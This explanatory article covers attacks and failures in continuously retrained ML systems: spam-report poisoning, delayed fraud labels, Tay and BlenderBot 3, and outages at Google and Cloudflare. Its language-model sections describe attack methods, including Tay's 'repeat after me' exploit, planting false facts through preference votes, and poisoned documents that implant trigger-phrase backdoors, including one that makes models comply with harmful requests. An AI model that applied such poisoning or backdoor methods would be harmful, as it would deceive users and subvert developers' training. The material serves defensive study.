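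Attackers can also use fake feedback to make a system punish someone innocent. In 2017, a group of 4chan forum users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. Others buy fake likes for somebody else's post, hoping the platform will punish its owner. Bursztein therefore advises operators never to penalize anyone based on feedback until they have checked that it's authentic and combined it with other evidence.

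### Poisoning with correct labels

Some poisoning attacks don't need false labels. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter, with messages correctly labeled as spam. They assumed an organization retrained the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the email its staff received. The attacker could write the text of a message but couldn't control its headers or get anyone to mark it as legitimate.

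The attack messages contained a huge number of ordinary words. Because the messages really were spam, the retrained filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and started blocking legitimate email. This can benefit a spammer, since people who keep losing legitimate email may turn the filter off.

In a training set of 10,000 messages, about 100 attack messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. The attacker supplied only 1% of the messages but far more than 1% of the text, because the attack messages were so long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original email. Limiting how many words each message could contribute would probably have weakened the attack.

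In a targeted version of the attack, the attacker tried to get one particular email blocked, such as a rival company's bid for a contract, by sending spam with words likely to appear in it. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 emails. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of the words, the filter's decision changed for 60% of the targets.

They then tested two defenses. One checked each message before adding it to the training set, by training small filters with and without it and comparing their errors on 50 other emails. Each broad attack message caused at least 6.8 more errors on legitimate email on average, while no ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4. A cutoff between those numbers caught every broad attack message without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary ones. This defense failed against the targeted attack because the targeted email hadn't arrived yet and so wasn't among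 the 50.

The other defense recalculated the thresholds for blocking email after each retraining. No legitimate email then went to the spam folder, but the filter classified almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data, so people would still have had to sort through the spam themselves.

### Faster retraining and the attacker's share

Frequent retraining limits how long a new disguise works, but it can also give an attacker more influence over a single update. Suppose an email service receives a million honest reports a day, spread evenly, and an attacker submits 10,000 false ones within an hour. The false reports would make up about 1% of the data in an update that uses the whole day's reports, but about 19% in an update that uses only that hour's.

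| Reports used for the update | Share that is false |
|---|---|
| Last 90 days | 0.01% |
| Last day | 1% |
| Last hour | 19% |

The service could retrain every hour on the last 90 days of reports, which would keep the attacker's share of the training data tiny. But honest reports about a new kind of spam would also be a tiny share, so the model would learn from them slowly. Retraining more often doesn't solve this problem, because the operator still has to decide how much weight to give recent reports.

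Limiting how many reports each account can submit makes it safer to give recent reports more weight. If the attacker controls 1,000 accounts and each can submit only one report an hour, the false share of the last hour's reports falls from 19% to 2.3%. Bursztein recommends such limits but adds that they have helped create a black market in accounts. Facebook also considered how reliable each person's earlier reports had been, which makes a newly bought account less useful.

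Another precaution is to run the new model alongside the current one on the same messages and look for unexpected differences. A patient attacker could get around this by shifting the model slightly with each update, so that no single change looks suspicious. Bursztein also recommends keeping a set of emails with trusted labels that every new model must classify correctly before launch. Since those labels stay the same, the test can reveal a gradual shift that comparisons between successive models would miss. The test can't reveal damage to kinds of email that aren't in the set, and someone has to keep adding new attacks to the set.

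Operators also combine filters that work in different ways. Gmail uses sender reputations, a large linear model and a deep neural network, among other methods, so a message has to get past all of them. Combining filters gives less protection against poisoning if they learn from the same reports. In 2007, for example, Gmail used people's "spam" and "not spam" clicks both to calculate sender reputations and to train its other filters. False reports don't change handwritten rules, but those rules don't adapt to new disguises until someone rewrites them.

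People review some of the difficult cases. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Pohl and colleagues, 2011) describes how Google combined automated and semi-automated checks on ads because blocking an honest advertiser and accepting a harmful ad are both serious mistakes. Human review and testing take time, which is scarce during an attack. But rushed changes can do damage even without an attacker, as when a faulty file for Cloudflare's bot filter disrupted many websites in 2025.

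### Late labels in card fraud

Labels usually take much longer to arrive for card fraud than for spam. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a real detection system. The payment terminal first checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and then simple rules block obvious fraud. More detailed rules and a machine-learning model then give approved payments a risk score. Investigators look at the riskiest ones, call the cardholders and record whether each payment was genuine.

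Investigators can check very few payments. The larger of the study's two datasets had more than 54 million payments over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. Around 0.2% of them, or roughly 360 a day, were fraudulent, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Cardholders report some of the other frauds. If nobody disputes a payment within a fixed period, such as a month, the bank treats it as genuine.

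A talk about the payment company Stripe, published by InfoQ, gives an example of a longer wait for fraud reports. On 31 December, engineers train a model on payments made up to the end of September and test it on those from October. They leave out November and December because many frauds from those months haven't been reported yet.

Suppose a bank retrains its model every night but uses only payments that are at least 60 days old. Thieves then start a new type of fraud, making 50 payments a day of $100 each. They take $300,000 in the first 60 days, while the model has no training examples of the fraud. If the model needs 500 examples to recognize it, it gets them on the seventieth night, when the loss has reached $350,000. Retraining every hour would save less than $5,000, the amount lost in one day. If the thieves change their method every two months, the model will learn to recognize each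 method just after they have stopped using it.

Investigators may not discover the new pattern either, because they check only payments with high scores and the model gives the new fraudulent payments low ones. Checking payments at random would be slow. If the bank has 180,000 payments a day and checks 100 at random, it will find one example of the new fraud about every 36 days.

Many fraud reports arrive much sooner than two months. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a real system and found that 1% of defrauded cards had been blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within ten days. At that rate, the bank would have 15 examples of the new pattern after one day. A new type of fraud would probably take longer to find than average, since the existing model wasn't trained to detect it. Still, a bank that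 always waits 60 days ignores reports it already has. Stripe uses fraud reports from card networks and early notices from banks to identify some frauds before customers formally dispute them.

The bank can't just add these early reports to its older data, because the most recent payments would then include confirmed frauds but hardly any confirmed genuine payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model only on payments that investigators had checked recently, and another on all payments once their labels were complete. The system averaged the two models' scores to decide which cards to check next.

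The combined system produced more precise alerts than a single model trained on both kinds of data. To test how well it adapted, the researchers joined nonconsecutive months of data to create a sudden change. After the change, the share of checked cards that turned out to be fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined system and by 12.5% with a model trained only on late labels.

The model trained only on investigated payments was good at picking the riskiest cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general, because nearly all its training examples were suspicious. The researchers tried to correct this by giving less weight to the kinds of payment that investigators were most likely to check, but this made the alerts less precise because those payments were also the most likely to be fraudulent.

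### The missing labels of blocked payments

When a filter blocks a payment, the bank doesn't find out what would have happened if it had gone through. If the model wrongly blocks all payments by customers from a small country, the bank never sees any of those payments turn out to be genuine. Retraining then preserves the error, as it did for the news site that never showed its better headline.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes ordinary label delay from cases where the model's own decisions determine which labels arrive. In those cases the measured error rate is biased, and waiting longer doesn't fix it. If labels are late for reasons unrelated to the model or the outcome, the measured rate is out of date but otherwise sound.

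A company can get the missing labels by making some decisions at random, as Bing did with ads. Manapat recommended this approach for Stripe's fraud models in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. Suppose a company wants to block 10,000 payments a day but lets through 1% of them at random. If 70 of those 100 turn out to be fraudulent, about 3,000 of the 10,000 were probably genuine. At $50 each, the 70 frauds cost $3,500 a day, and the company still has to wait to learn which payments were fraudulent.

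Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that even random checks can't establish today's risk if their results arrive late. The payments that a bank approved automatically this morning could all be genuine or all be fraudulent, and the labels it has today would be the same in either case. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how quickly the risk can change. Deng's method calculates an upper limit from random checks and adds an allowance for their age:

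limit on current risk = limit from past checks + (assumed maximum change per day × average age of the checks in days)

Suppose a bank will approve a group of payments automatically only if it can show that their fraud rate is at most 1%. Past checks indicate a rate of at most 0.5%, and the bank assumes that the rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points a day. If the checks are 30 days old on average, the rate could now be as high as 0.8%, so the bank can approve the payments. If they are 60 days old, it could be as high as 1.1%, so analysts have to review the payments. The bank must choose the maximum daily increase itself, and an attacker with a new method could easily exceed it.

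In simulations on three financial-crime datasets with no allowance for change, Deng's method automated between 67% and 84% of decisions. Analysts still had to review between 24% and 46% of cases, including random checks on automated decisions. Too few checks delayed the start of automation, while too many used up the time it was supposed to save. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that random checks are practical. They expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine, because each one takes time away from a more suspicious case.

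### Attacks that nobody counts

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) gives the same percentage for phishing and malware. Even at 99.9%, about 10,000 unwanted emails would get through every minute, or about 14 million a day.

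To calculate the percentage, Google needs to know how many bad emails it missed, but it can't count those that neither its filters nor its users recognized. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam than before. If Gmail now catches 99.9% of spam and the model alone accounts for the improvement, the earlier system would have caught only about 83% of the same spam. More likely, the two figures count different things, or the amount of spam increased.

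Google's advertising figures have a similar gap. According to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*, the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads that year and stopped over 99% of rule-breaking ads before anyone saw them. Neither number includes harmful ads that nobody identified. The total could rise because Google's filters improved or because scammers submitted more ads.

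Stripe's *How we built it* says the company wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. This figure must rest on an estimate, since nobody can dispute a blocked payment. Stripe has also reported progress against card testing, in which criminals make small charges to find out which stolen cards still work. Its head of applied machine learning, quoted in the financial-technology publication WhiteSight, said a new model raised the share of attacks detected on its largest customers from 59% to 97%, with no increase in wrongly declined payments.

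That is a large improvement in detecting the attacks Stripe knows about. But if Stripe catches 97 of 100 known attacks and there are another 50 it has never identified, the true detection rate is about 65%. Attacks designed to look like normal activity are the most likely to be missing from the count. In 2011, eCampus News quoted researchers who studied automated accounts that imitate real people. They said the effectiveness of defenses like Facebook's against such accounts was poorly understood.

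Facebook measured how often a filter blocked legitimate activity by turning off the filter's response for a small group of users. If a recipient accepted a friend request that the filter would have blocked, the filter was probably wrong. To estimate missed attacks, people must carefully examine a random sample of what the filter let through. Operators have good reason to keep the results private, because other attackers could learn what works from a list of missed attacks.

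## Chatbots and language models manipulated through user input

A chatbot that learns from its conversations can be easier to poison than a spam filter, because anyone can talk to it. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew within a day because of its racist posts. There is good evidence that users got Tay to post racist text, but much less evidence that it learned anything from them, although many writers say that users taught it to be racist.

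### Tay's sixteen hours online

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps. The company meant it to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 by writing like a 19-year-old. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, the Microsoft researcher Kati London promised before the launch that "the more you talk to her the smarter she gets".

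Within hours Tay was praising Hitler and insulting feminists. It posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, according to a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. That is about 100 a minute, far too many for staff to read before they appeared. Tay signed off shortly after midnight, and Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst tweets.

Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologized in the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Lee said Microsoft had stress-tested Tay but had made a "critical oversight". The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) pointed out that Lee didn't specify what the company had overlooked.

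On 30 March Tay came back and posted a rapid stream of tweets before its account went private. Microsoft said it had put the bot online by accident during testing, according to Fortune (2016).

### Repeating is not learning

Tay had a function that made it repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News describes a user who tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark. Tay declined to comment on such issues, but when the user then asked it to repeat an antisemitic remark, it did. Microsoft had given Tay some filters for vulgar language, but they evidently didn't cover everything it repeated.

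Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed a timeline on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the 4chan forum started a thread about Tay at 11 a.m. and tried for hours to provoke it, but Thomas found little lasting effect. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered the repeat function by accident, and five minutes later instructions for using it were on 4chan.

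Thomas first wrote that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system and that the bot later reused them. He withdrew the claim the same day because he had searched for examples of reuse and found none. He concluded that the function was probably a handwritten rule that developers had forgotten to remove. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* takes the same view and describes Tay as "backdoored, not turned". But Thomas had no access to Tay's code and acknowledged that he could be wrong. In 2020, IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* said it was still unclear whether the function was built in or learned.

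Nobody has published a count of the offensive tweets that came from the function. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) attributes "many" of the nastiest ones to it, and The Washington Post and BuzzFeed News are no more precise. Microsoft had the logs to count them, but the public has only the surviving tweets and screenshots. The screenshots are a poor sample because people shared the most shocking replies and could crop out the request that produced them.

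Tay also posted some offensive tweets without being asked to repeat anything. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". That reply may have resulted from the day's abuse, but Tay could equally have clumsily combined phrases from the public data Microsoft had built it on before the launch. Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and declared its love for feminism within the same 15 hours, so its outputs don't appear to have shifted steadily in one direction.

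Microsoft could help settle the question by giving the same neutral prompts to Tay as it was at launch and as it was 16 hours later, with no previous conversation in either case. If only the later version gave racist answers, and they contained phrases that users had sent that day, that would be strong evidence of learning. Microsoft came closest to saying that this had happened in its first statement, where it wrote that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", but it offered no such comparison in that statement or in its apology.

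The stronger version of the story, that Tay trained on the abusive messages, has nevertheless become a standard example of poisoning. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) introduces a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that Microsoft, the research organization MITRE and other contributors released that year. The catalogue's *Case Studies Page* states that users poisoned Tay's training data, which led it to generate more reprehensible material. Microsoft's involvement gives the statement some weight, because the company knew how Tay worked. But the entry cites only the 2016 apology and the IEEE Spectrum article, and adds no evidence. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) repeats the claim.

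A chatbot could learn this way. Thomas quotes an anonymous developer whose bot became "casually racist" a day or two after its launch. The developer traced the change in the logs to one particularly hostile user and left the bot running. After a few months of other conversations, it made racist remarks less often but had not stopped. The story is only an anecdote, but it links particular messages to the bot's later behaviour, and that link is missing for Tay.

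### Why Xiaoice lasted longer

Microsoft had reason to expect a better result, because its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice had been running since May 2014 and, according to Lee's post as reported by PCWorld, was "delighting" 40 million people. Lee presented Tay as a test of whether a similar bot would be as popular in a very different culture. He attributed Tay's failure to the attack and the oversight, and didn't compare how the two bots learned or what each filtered.

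Microsoft's own papers make it unlikely that the difference arose because Xiaoice learned less from its users. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) recommends that social chatbots learn continuously from their interactions. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) reports that about 70% of Xiaoice's responses came from its own past conversations. Xiaoice stored pairs of messages and replies, and searched them for a suitable answer. Microsoft first screened the pairs to remove inappropriate content and replies that didn't fit the bot's personality, so an abusive message had to pass this check before Xiaoice could reuse it with someone else. The 70% figure is from 2018 and may not describe the bot in 2016.

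Xiaoice also filtered "a range of topics", as Microsoft confirmed in November 2016 (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). Reporters had found that it gave evasive answers to questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and even Donald Trump. When asked about toppling the Communist Party, it replied that the user would take a screenshot if it answered. Tay similarly gave nearly identical disapproving replies whenever people raised Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. But staff can prepare such replies only for subjects they expect.

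Even Xiaoice's filters had gaps. Before the bot disappeared in 2017 from a chat app run by the Chinese company Tencent, it told a user that its "China dream is to go to America", as Fortune (2017) reported from screenshots. Again, the screenshots don't show whether users had taught it the answer.

Tay's failure proves that strangers can make a large company's chatbot offensive within hours, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without comparable trouble. The risk still can't be put at one in three, because the bots had different users, filters and languages, and because journalists rarely write about a chatbot that nobody has managed to corrupt. Calculating a rate would require a list of all the bots that learned from the public, including those that nobody attacked and those whose operators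 didn't disclose an attack.

### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta returned to the idea in August 2022 with a public test of BlenderBot 3 in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion weights that could search the internet. Users could give each reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs down, the bot asked for the reason, such as the reply being off topic, nonsensical or rude. The weights didn't change during the conversation. Meta collected the feedback for researchers to study and use in training a later version.

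Within days, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that BlenderBot 3 had repeated antisemitic stereotypes and false claims about the 2020 US election. The bot's weights were fixed, so it can't have learned these from users after launch. They must have come from its earlier training, its internet searches or the conversation itself. The same sources could account for Tay's unprompted remarks.

Meta responded that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages, or fewer than 300, as inappropriate. But only about a quarter of the participants had given feedback, and someone who had deliberately provoked an offensive reply might well give it a thumbs up.

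*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) divides users into "helpers", who give honest feedback, and "trolls", who don't. Its benchmark, SafetyMix, tests whether a model can learn to tell safe language from toxic language when various kinds of troll have supplied some of the labels. In a variety of settings, methods that look for suspicious users worked better than methods that look for suspicious examples. The results were similar on conversations from a deployed chatbot.

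Several labels from the same user identify a troll more reliably than one wrong label does. Suppose, for example, that a fifth of users are trolls, who give the wrong label 90% of the time, and the rest are helpers, who make honest mistakes 10% of the time. A wrong label then has a 69% chance of coming from a troll, so banning its author would punish a helper 31% of the time. If at least four of a user's five labels are wrong, the chance that the user is a troll is 99.8%.

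An operator doesn't know which labels are wrong, but for each user it can train a model on everyone else's labels and count how often that user disagrees with the model. This works if most of the feedback is honest. If trolls supply most of the labels, the model learns their view and the helpers look suspicious. An attacker can also spread the false labels over many accounts. If each account gives only one label, the operator is back to the 69% in the example. An attacker might also give honest feedback for months and save the false labels for one subject.

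Meta eventually trained a chatbot on the public's conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues present BlenderBot 3x, which learned from the collected data after the researchers had tried to limit the influence of trolls. People preferred it to BlenderBot 3, and it gave safer responses in difficult conversations. This is good evidence that public feedback can improve a chatbot despite trolls, if researchers have months to sort through it. It doesn't show that automatic filtering would be enough for a model that updates every hour. Meta released the data to other researchers, but BlenderBot didn't become a continuously learning product. Meta closed the demonstration and archived ParlAI, the software project behind it.

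### Votes that add a false fact

Trolls in the SafetyMix tests mislabeled text as safe or toxic. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed that users' votes can also teach a model a particular falsehood, even though each vote is only a yes or a no.

The attack exploits preference tuning, a common form of post-training that makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answers people voted for. The attacker can't edit the model's answers but can influence them through the prompt. In the experiments, the attacker's prompt led the model to randomly produce either a planted statement or a harmless one. The attacker then voted for the planted statement or against the harmless one. After preference tuning on data that included these votes, the model was more likely to produce the planted content for other users, whose prompts contained nothing malicious.

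Hilel and colleagues used this method to insert facts new to the model, fake financial news, and insecure coding habits. A single user could do this with only the ability to write prompts and vote. The attack in effect adds a training step to Tay's repeat function, so a user's words can affect what the model tells everyone, rather than only appearing in a single tweet.

The researchers did the preference tuning themselves and didn't alter a commercial chatbot. A real developer trains on a selection of conversations, and the attacker doesn't know whether the planted ones will be among them. The developer could block the simplest versions of the attack by removing conversations in which the user dictates the answer, or by limiting how many votes one person can contribute, much as email services limit spam reports. The developer could also test the updated model before release, but a test is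 unlikely to include a question about an obscure invented fact.

Learning from user input can also go wrong without an attacker, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering after an update in 2025. Many people noticed that change because it affected ordinary conversations. A planted fact could be harder to notice, since it may come up only when someone asks about its subject.

### When more data doesn't dilute the poison

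A popular chatbot collects so much text and feedback that one might expect honest users' contributions to outweigh a single attacker's. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption about pre-training in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions.

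The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added a fixed number of documents designed to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a specific signal appears. In this case, the model would produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The backdoor didn't work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250, or about 420,000 tokens, it worked in models of every size.

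| Weights in the model | Training text, in tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attacker needed no more documents. This is probably because the clean text contained nothing about the chosen phrase, so adding more of it didn't weaken the link between the phrase and gibberish. More clean text would make it harder to get the model to name the wrong capital of France, because it would add to the huge number of correct documents the attacker has to compete with.

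This affects how long the training window should be. A longer window dilutes an attacker's contribution, as in the earlier email example, which helps against attacks on common words or popular questions. When an attack targets a rare phrase, the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, and a longer window could even give the attacker more time to insert enough of them.

Producing gibberish is a convenient behaviour to study because it is harmless and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues don't show that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour, or for frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion weights. The attacker also has to get the documents into the training data, and the developer's later post-training might remove the backdoor. Still, one person could write 250 web pages, but not a fixed percentage of a frontier model's training text.

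In smaller experiments, the researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to how a deployed model would learn from its users. *The "Sure" Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) later used fine-tuning to test a more serious behaviour, a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. None of the poisoned examples contained a harmful answer, so a filter that checked only for harmful answers would have missed them all. The backdoor became reliable after tens of poisoned examples. That number hardly changed between training sets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples, or between models with one billion and eight billion weights.

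## Outage records and interviews with engineers

Systems that change often also break when no one attacks them, usually for ordinary reasons such as a faulty database query or a missing data feed. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), the longest published record, reviews the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest continuously running machine-learning pipelines.

### Fifteen years of outages at Google

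Papasian and Underwood classified each outage by whether it had to do with machine learning or could have happened to any software, and by whether it came from spreading the work over many machines. For example, a badly chosen step size is a machine-learning fault that could occur on a single computer. A scheduler that starts two jobs in the wrong order is a distributed-systems fault unrelated to machine learning.

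Most of the outages were not centered on machine learning. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of the 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a Google engineer's talk about the same review, classifies 30% as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". The 37.5% and 30% figures may differ because a cause can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it.

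Typical causes included scheduling mistakes, overloaded machines, poorly tested releases and incorrect joins of data from several sources. Google built Photon's registry of click IDs to prevent one kind of incorrect join.

Ninety-six outages in about 15 years is roughly six a year, but without the number of updates it's impossible to calculate a failure rate per update. The count also gives a short delay the same weight as a month of bad predictions. It includes only outages that somebody noticed, and a model that gets slightly worse can be harder to notice than a pipeline that stops. Underwood (2021) said in a later talk that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are first detected in public. The true share of machine-learning faults may therefore be higher than 30% or 37.5%.

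### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. One of its models scores each request to help websites decide whether to block it as a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, the traits it uses to score a request. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its account of the outage that it regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

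| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the permissions on a database |
| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' websites start seeing errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers bypass the failing software for two services, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers start working on restoring an earlier feature file |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and successfully test an old one |
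| 14:30 | The old file is live worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The new permissions let the query that built the file see a second set of tables, so it listed features repeatedly. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had reserved memory for at most 200. The faulty file had more than 200, and the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-routing software crashed when it read the file. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size, but doubling 60 features gives only 120, so many of them must have appeared more than twice.)

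The older version of the software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked bots by their score would have turned away real visitors, which is harder to spot than an error page.

Engineers first suspected a huge denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a network with traffic. The network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error, and Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's systems, also happened to go down. The failures came and went because Cloudflare was updating the database cluster in stages. A new file was generated every five minutes, and it could be good or bad depending on which part of the cluster was used. Updating in stages made the fault harder to recognize, although it is normally a safeguard, and it didn't limit the damage because each file went to the whole network at once.

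The main disruption lasted about three hours. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected. Engineers ended the disruption by no longer producing the file, distributing an old copy and restarting the routing software. Cloudflare said it would start checking its own files as strictly as it checks files from users, and add more switches that can turn off a feature across the network.

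An automated update to the model's list of inputs went wrong, and ordinary software couldn't handle the result. Nothing the model had learned caused the failure. But a company that sends out new weights every few minutes relies on the same kind of automated distribution, so a similar fault could stop a continuously updated model even if its training had gone perfectly.

Published incident reports contain far more crashes than quiet failures because companies are under more pressure to explain problems that people notice. Cloudflare had to explain an outage that a large part of the internet had seen, but a company whose recommendations get slightly worse for a week does not have to explain that.

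### Dependencies that nobody recorded

Cloudflare's query worked only while it could see a single set of tables, and nobody had made that condition explicit. A decade earlier, Sculley, Holt and colleagues had described many such hidden dependencies in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, drawing on their experience at Google. They didn't count how often each kind caused an outage, but they estimated that learning code might make up at most 5% of a mature system, which makes it less surprising that most of the outages in Google's pipeline had other causes.

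One concern is the undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the model's owner knowing. Suppose an ad team's model overestimates click rates by a fifth. An email team finds the predictions in a shared log and sends customers every offer with a predicted rate above 5%. The ad team then corrects the error, and an offer that used to score 5.5% now scores 4.6%. The email team's system drops it, although customers are as likely to click on it as before. If the ad model updates every hour, the actual click rate that corresponds to the 5% cutoff can change every hour.

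A model can also depend on another model by taking its output as an input. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of that input until someone has checked the new version, but the copy can become outdated. To prevent undeclared consumers, they recommend restricting access to a model's output so that anyone who wants to use it has to ask.

Two systems can influence each other without exchanging data. If one model picks the products on a page and another picks the reviews, a change to the first alters what people click on, and therefore the second model's training data. Sculley and colleagues add that trading models at two competing investment firms could affect each other through the market. Neither firm could find that loop by inspecting its own software.

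### What engineers told interviewers

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers responsible for live models, six each from small, medium-sized and large companies. The engineers worked on applications including ads, banking, self-driving cars and chatbots. The researchers found them through professional contacts and open calls in online groups, so the sample doesn't represent the whole industry. But the interviews were anonymous, which probably made the engineers franker than people who write papers for their employers.

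The engineers retrained their models at intervals from an hour to several months, and none described using a formula or other scientific method to choose the interval. Training took one team three to four hours, so the team started each run as soon as the last one ended. Another team retrained daily because a single daily job was simple to manage.

The engineers worried surprisingly little about gradual drift, because frequent retraining handled it. One engineer, asked for an example of a drift problem, couldn't think of a good one. Missing or corrupted data and late labels caused more trouble. An engineer in finance always waited at least two weeks for feedback and didn't know how well the live models were doing in the meantime.

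Some faults never set off an alarm. One engineer recalled a large code change that accidentally reversed the correct answers in some training data. A colleague noticed the error while reading the code. It would have reduced accuracy only slightly in production, and the engineer could think of no other way the team would have found it.

Other alarms go off needlessly. If a team monitors 200 inputs and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, it can expect an average of two a day. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Some people responded by silencing alerts, which can hide a real failure.

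More recent surveys suggest detection is still slow. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. About 40% said finding and fixing a problem took them from three days to more than a week. In three days, a model that retrains every hour goes through 72 more versions. However, two-thirds of the respondents worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the figure may not apply to companies like Google or ByteDance.

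In the same survey, 77% said they monitored their live systems. Murphy and Underwood's *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* cites another survey, from 2024, in which half of the respondents didn't monitor their model's performance in production. Both figures could be right, since a team can track how fast a model answers without checking whether the answers are good.

In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (2025), another survey, engineers most often said they would retrain a live model that malfunctions. One participant preferred to undo recent changes, which is safer than retraining when the cause is corrupt data. There is still little evidence from in-depth interviews with engineers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, drew on only eight interview studies.

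### Safeguards around an update

Operators usually combine several safeguards, because each works against different faults.

| Safeguard | Helps against | Helps less against |
|---|---|---|
| Data checks, which reject missing or impossible values | A price feed that suddenly contains only zeros | False values that look plausible |
| Size limits | A file several times its usual size | A file of normal size with the wrong contents |
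| Shadow running, in which a new model makes live predictions that nobody sees | Crashes, slow answers and strange predictions | Harm that depends on how people react |
| Canary release, in which a small share of users gets the new version first | Common faults that appear quickly | Rare faults and slow damage |
| Rollback | A bad update that the operator notices soon | Damage that has already reached the training data |
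| Stop switch, which halts updates or turns off a feature | A fault that is still spreading | A fault that nobody has noticed |

A limit also needs a safe response when something exceeds it. Cloudflare's software had a size limit but crashed when a file exceeded it. A check before distribution could have rejected the file and left the previous one in place for another five minutes.

Shadow running can't show how people would respond to a new recommender, because users never see its recommendations. Ten of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study described releasing new models in stages, sometimes starting with 1% of traffic. If a service handles a million requests a day, a one-day canary release at 1% covers 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in that sample.

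Canary releases also take time. If a canary lasts an hour and training produces new weights every five minutes, 12 newer versions exist by the time it ends. The operator can test one version an hour and give up some freshness, or release most versions without a full test. Murphy and Underwood add that people's behaviour changes during a long test and that other models running at the same time can affect the results, so the operator may have no stable baseline.

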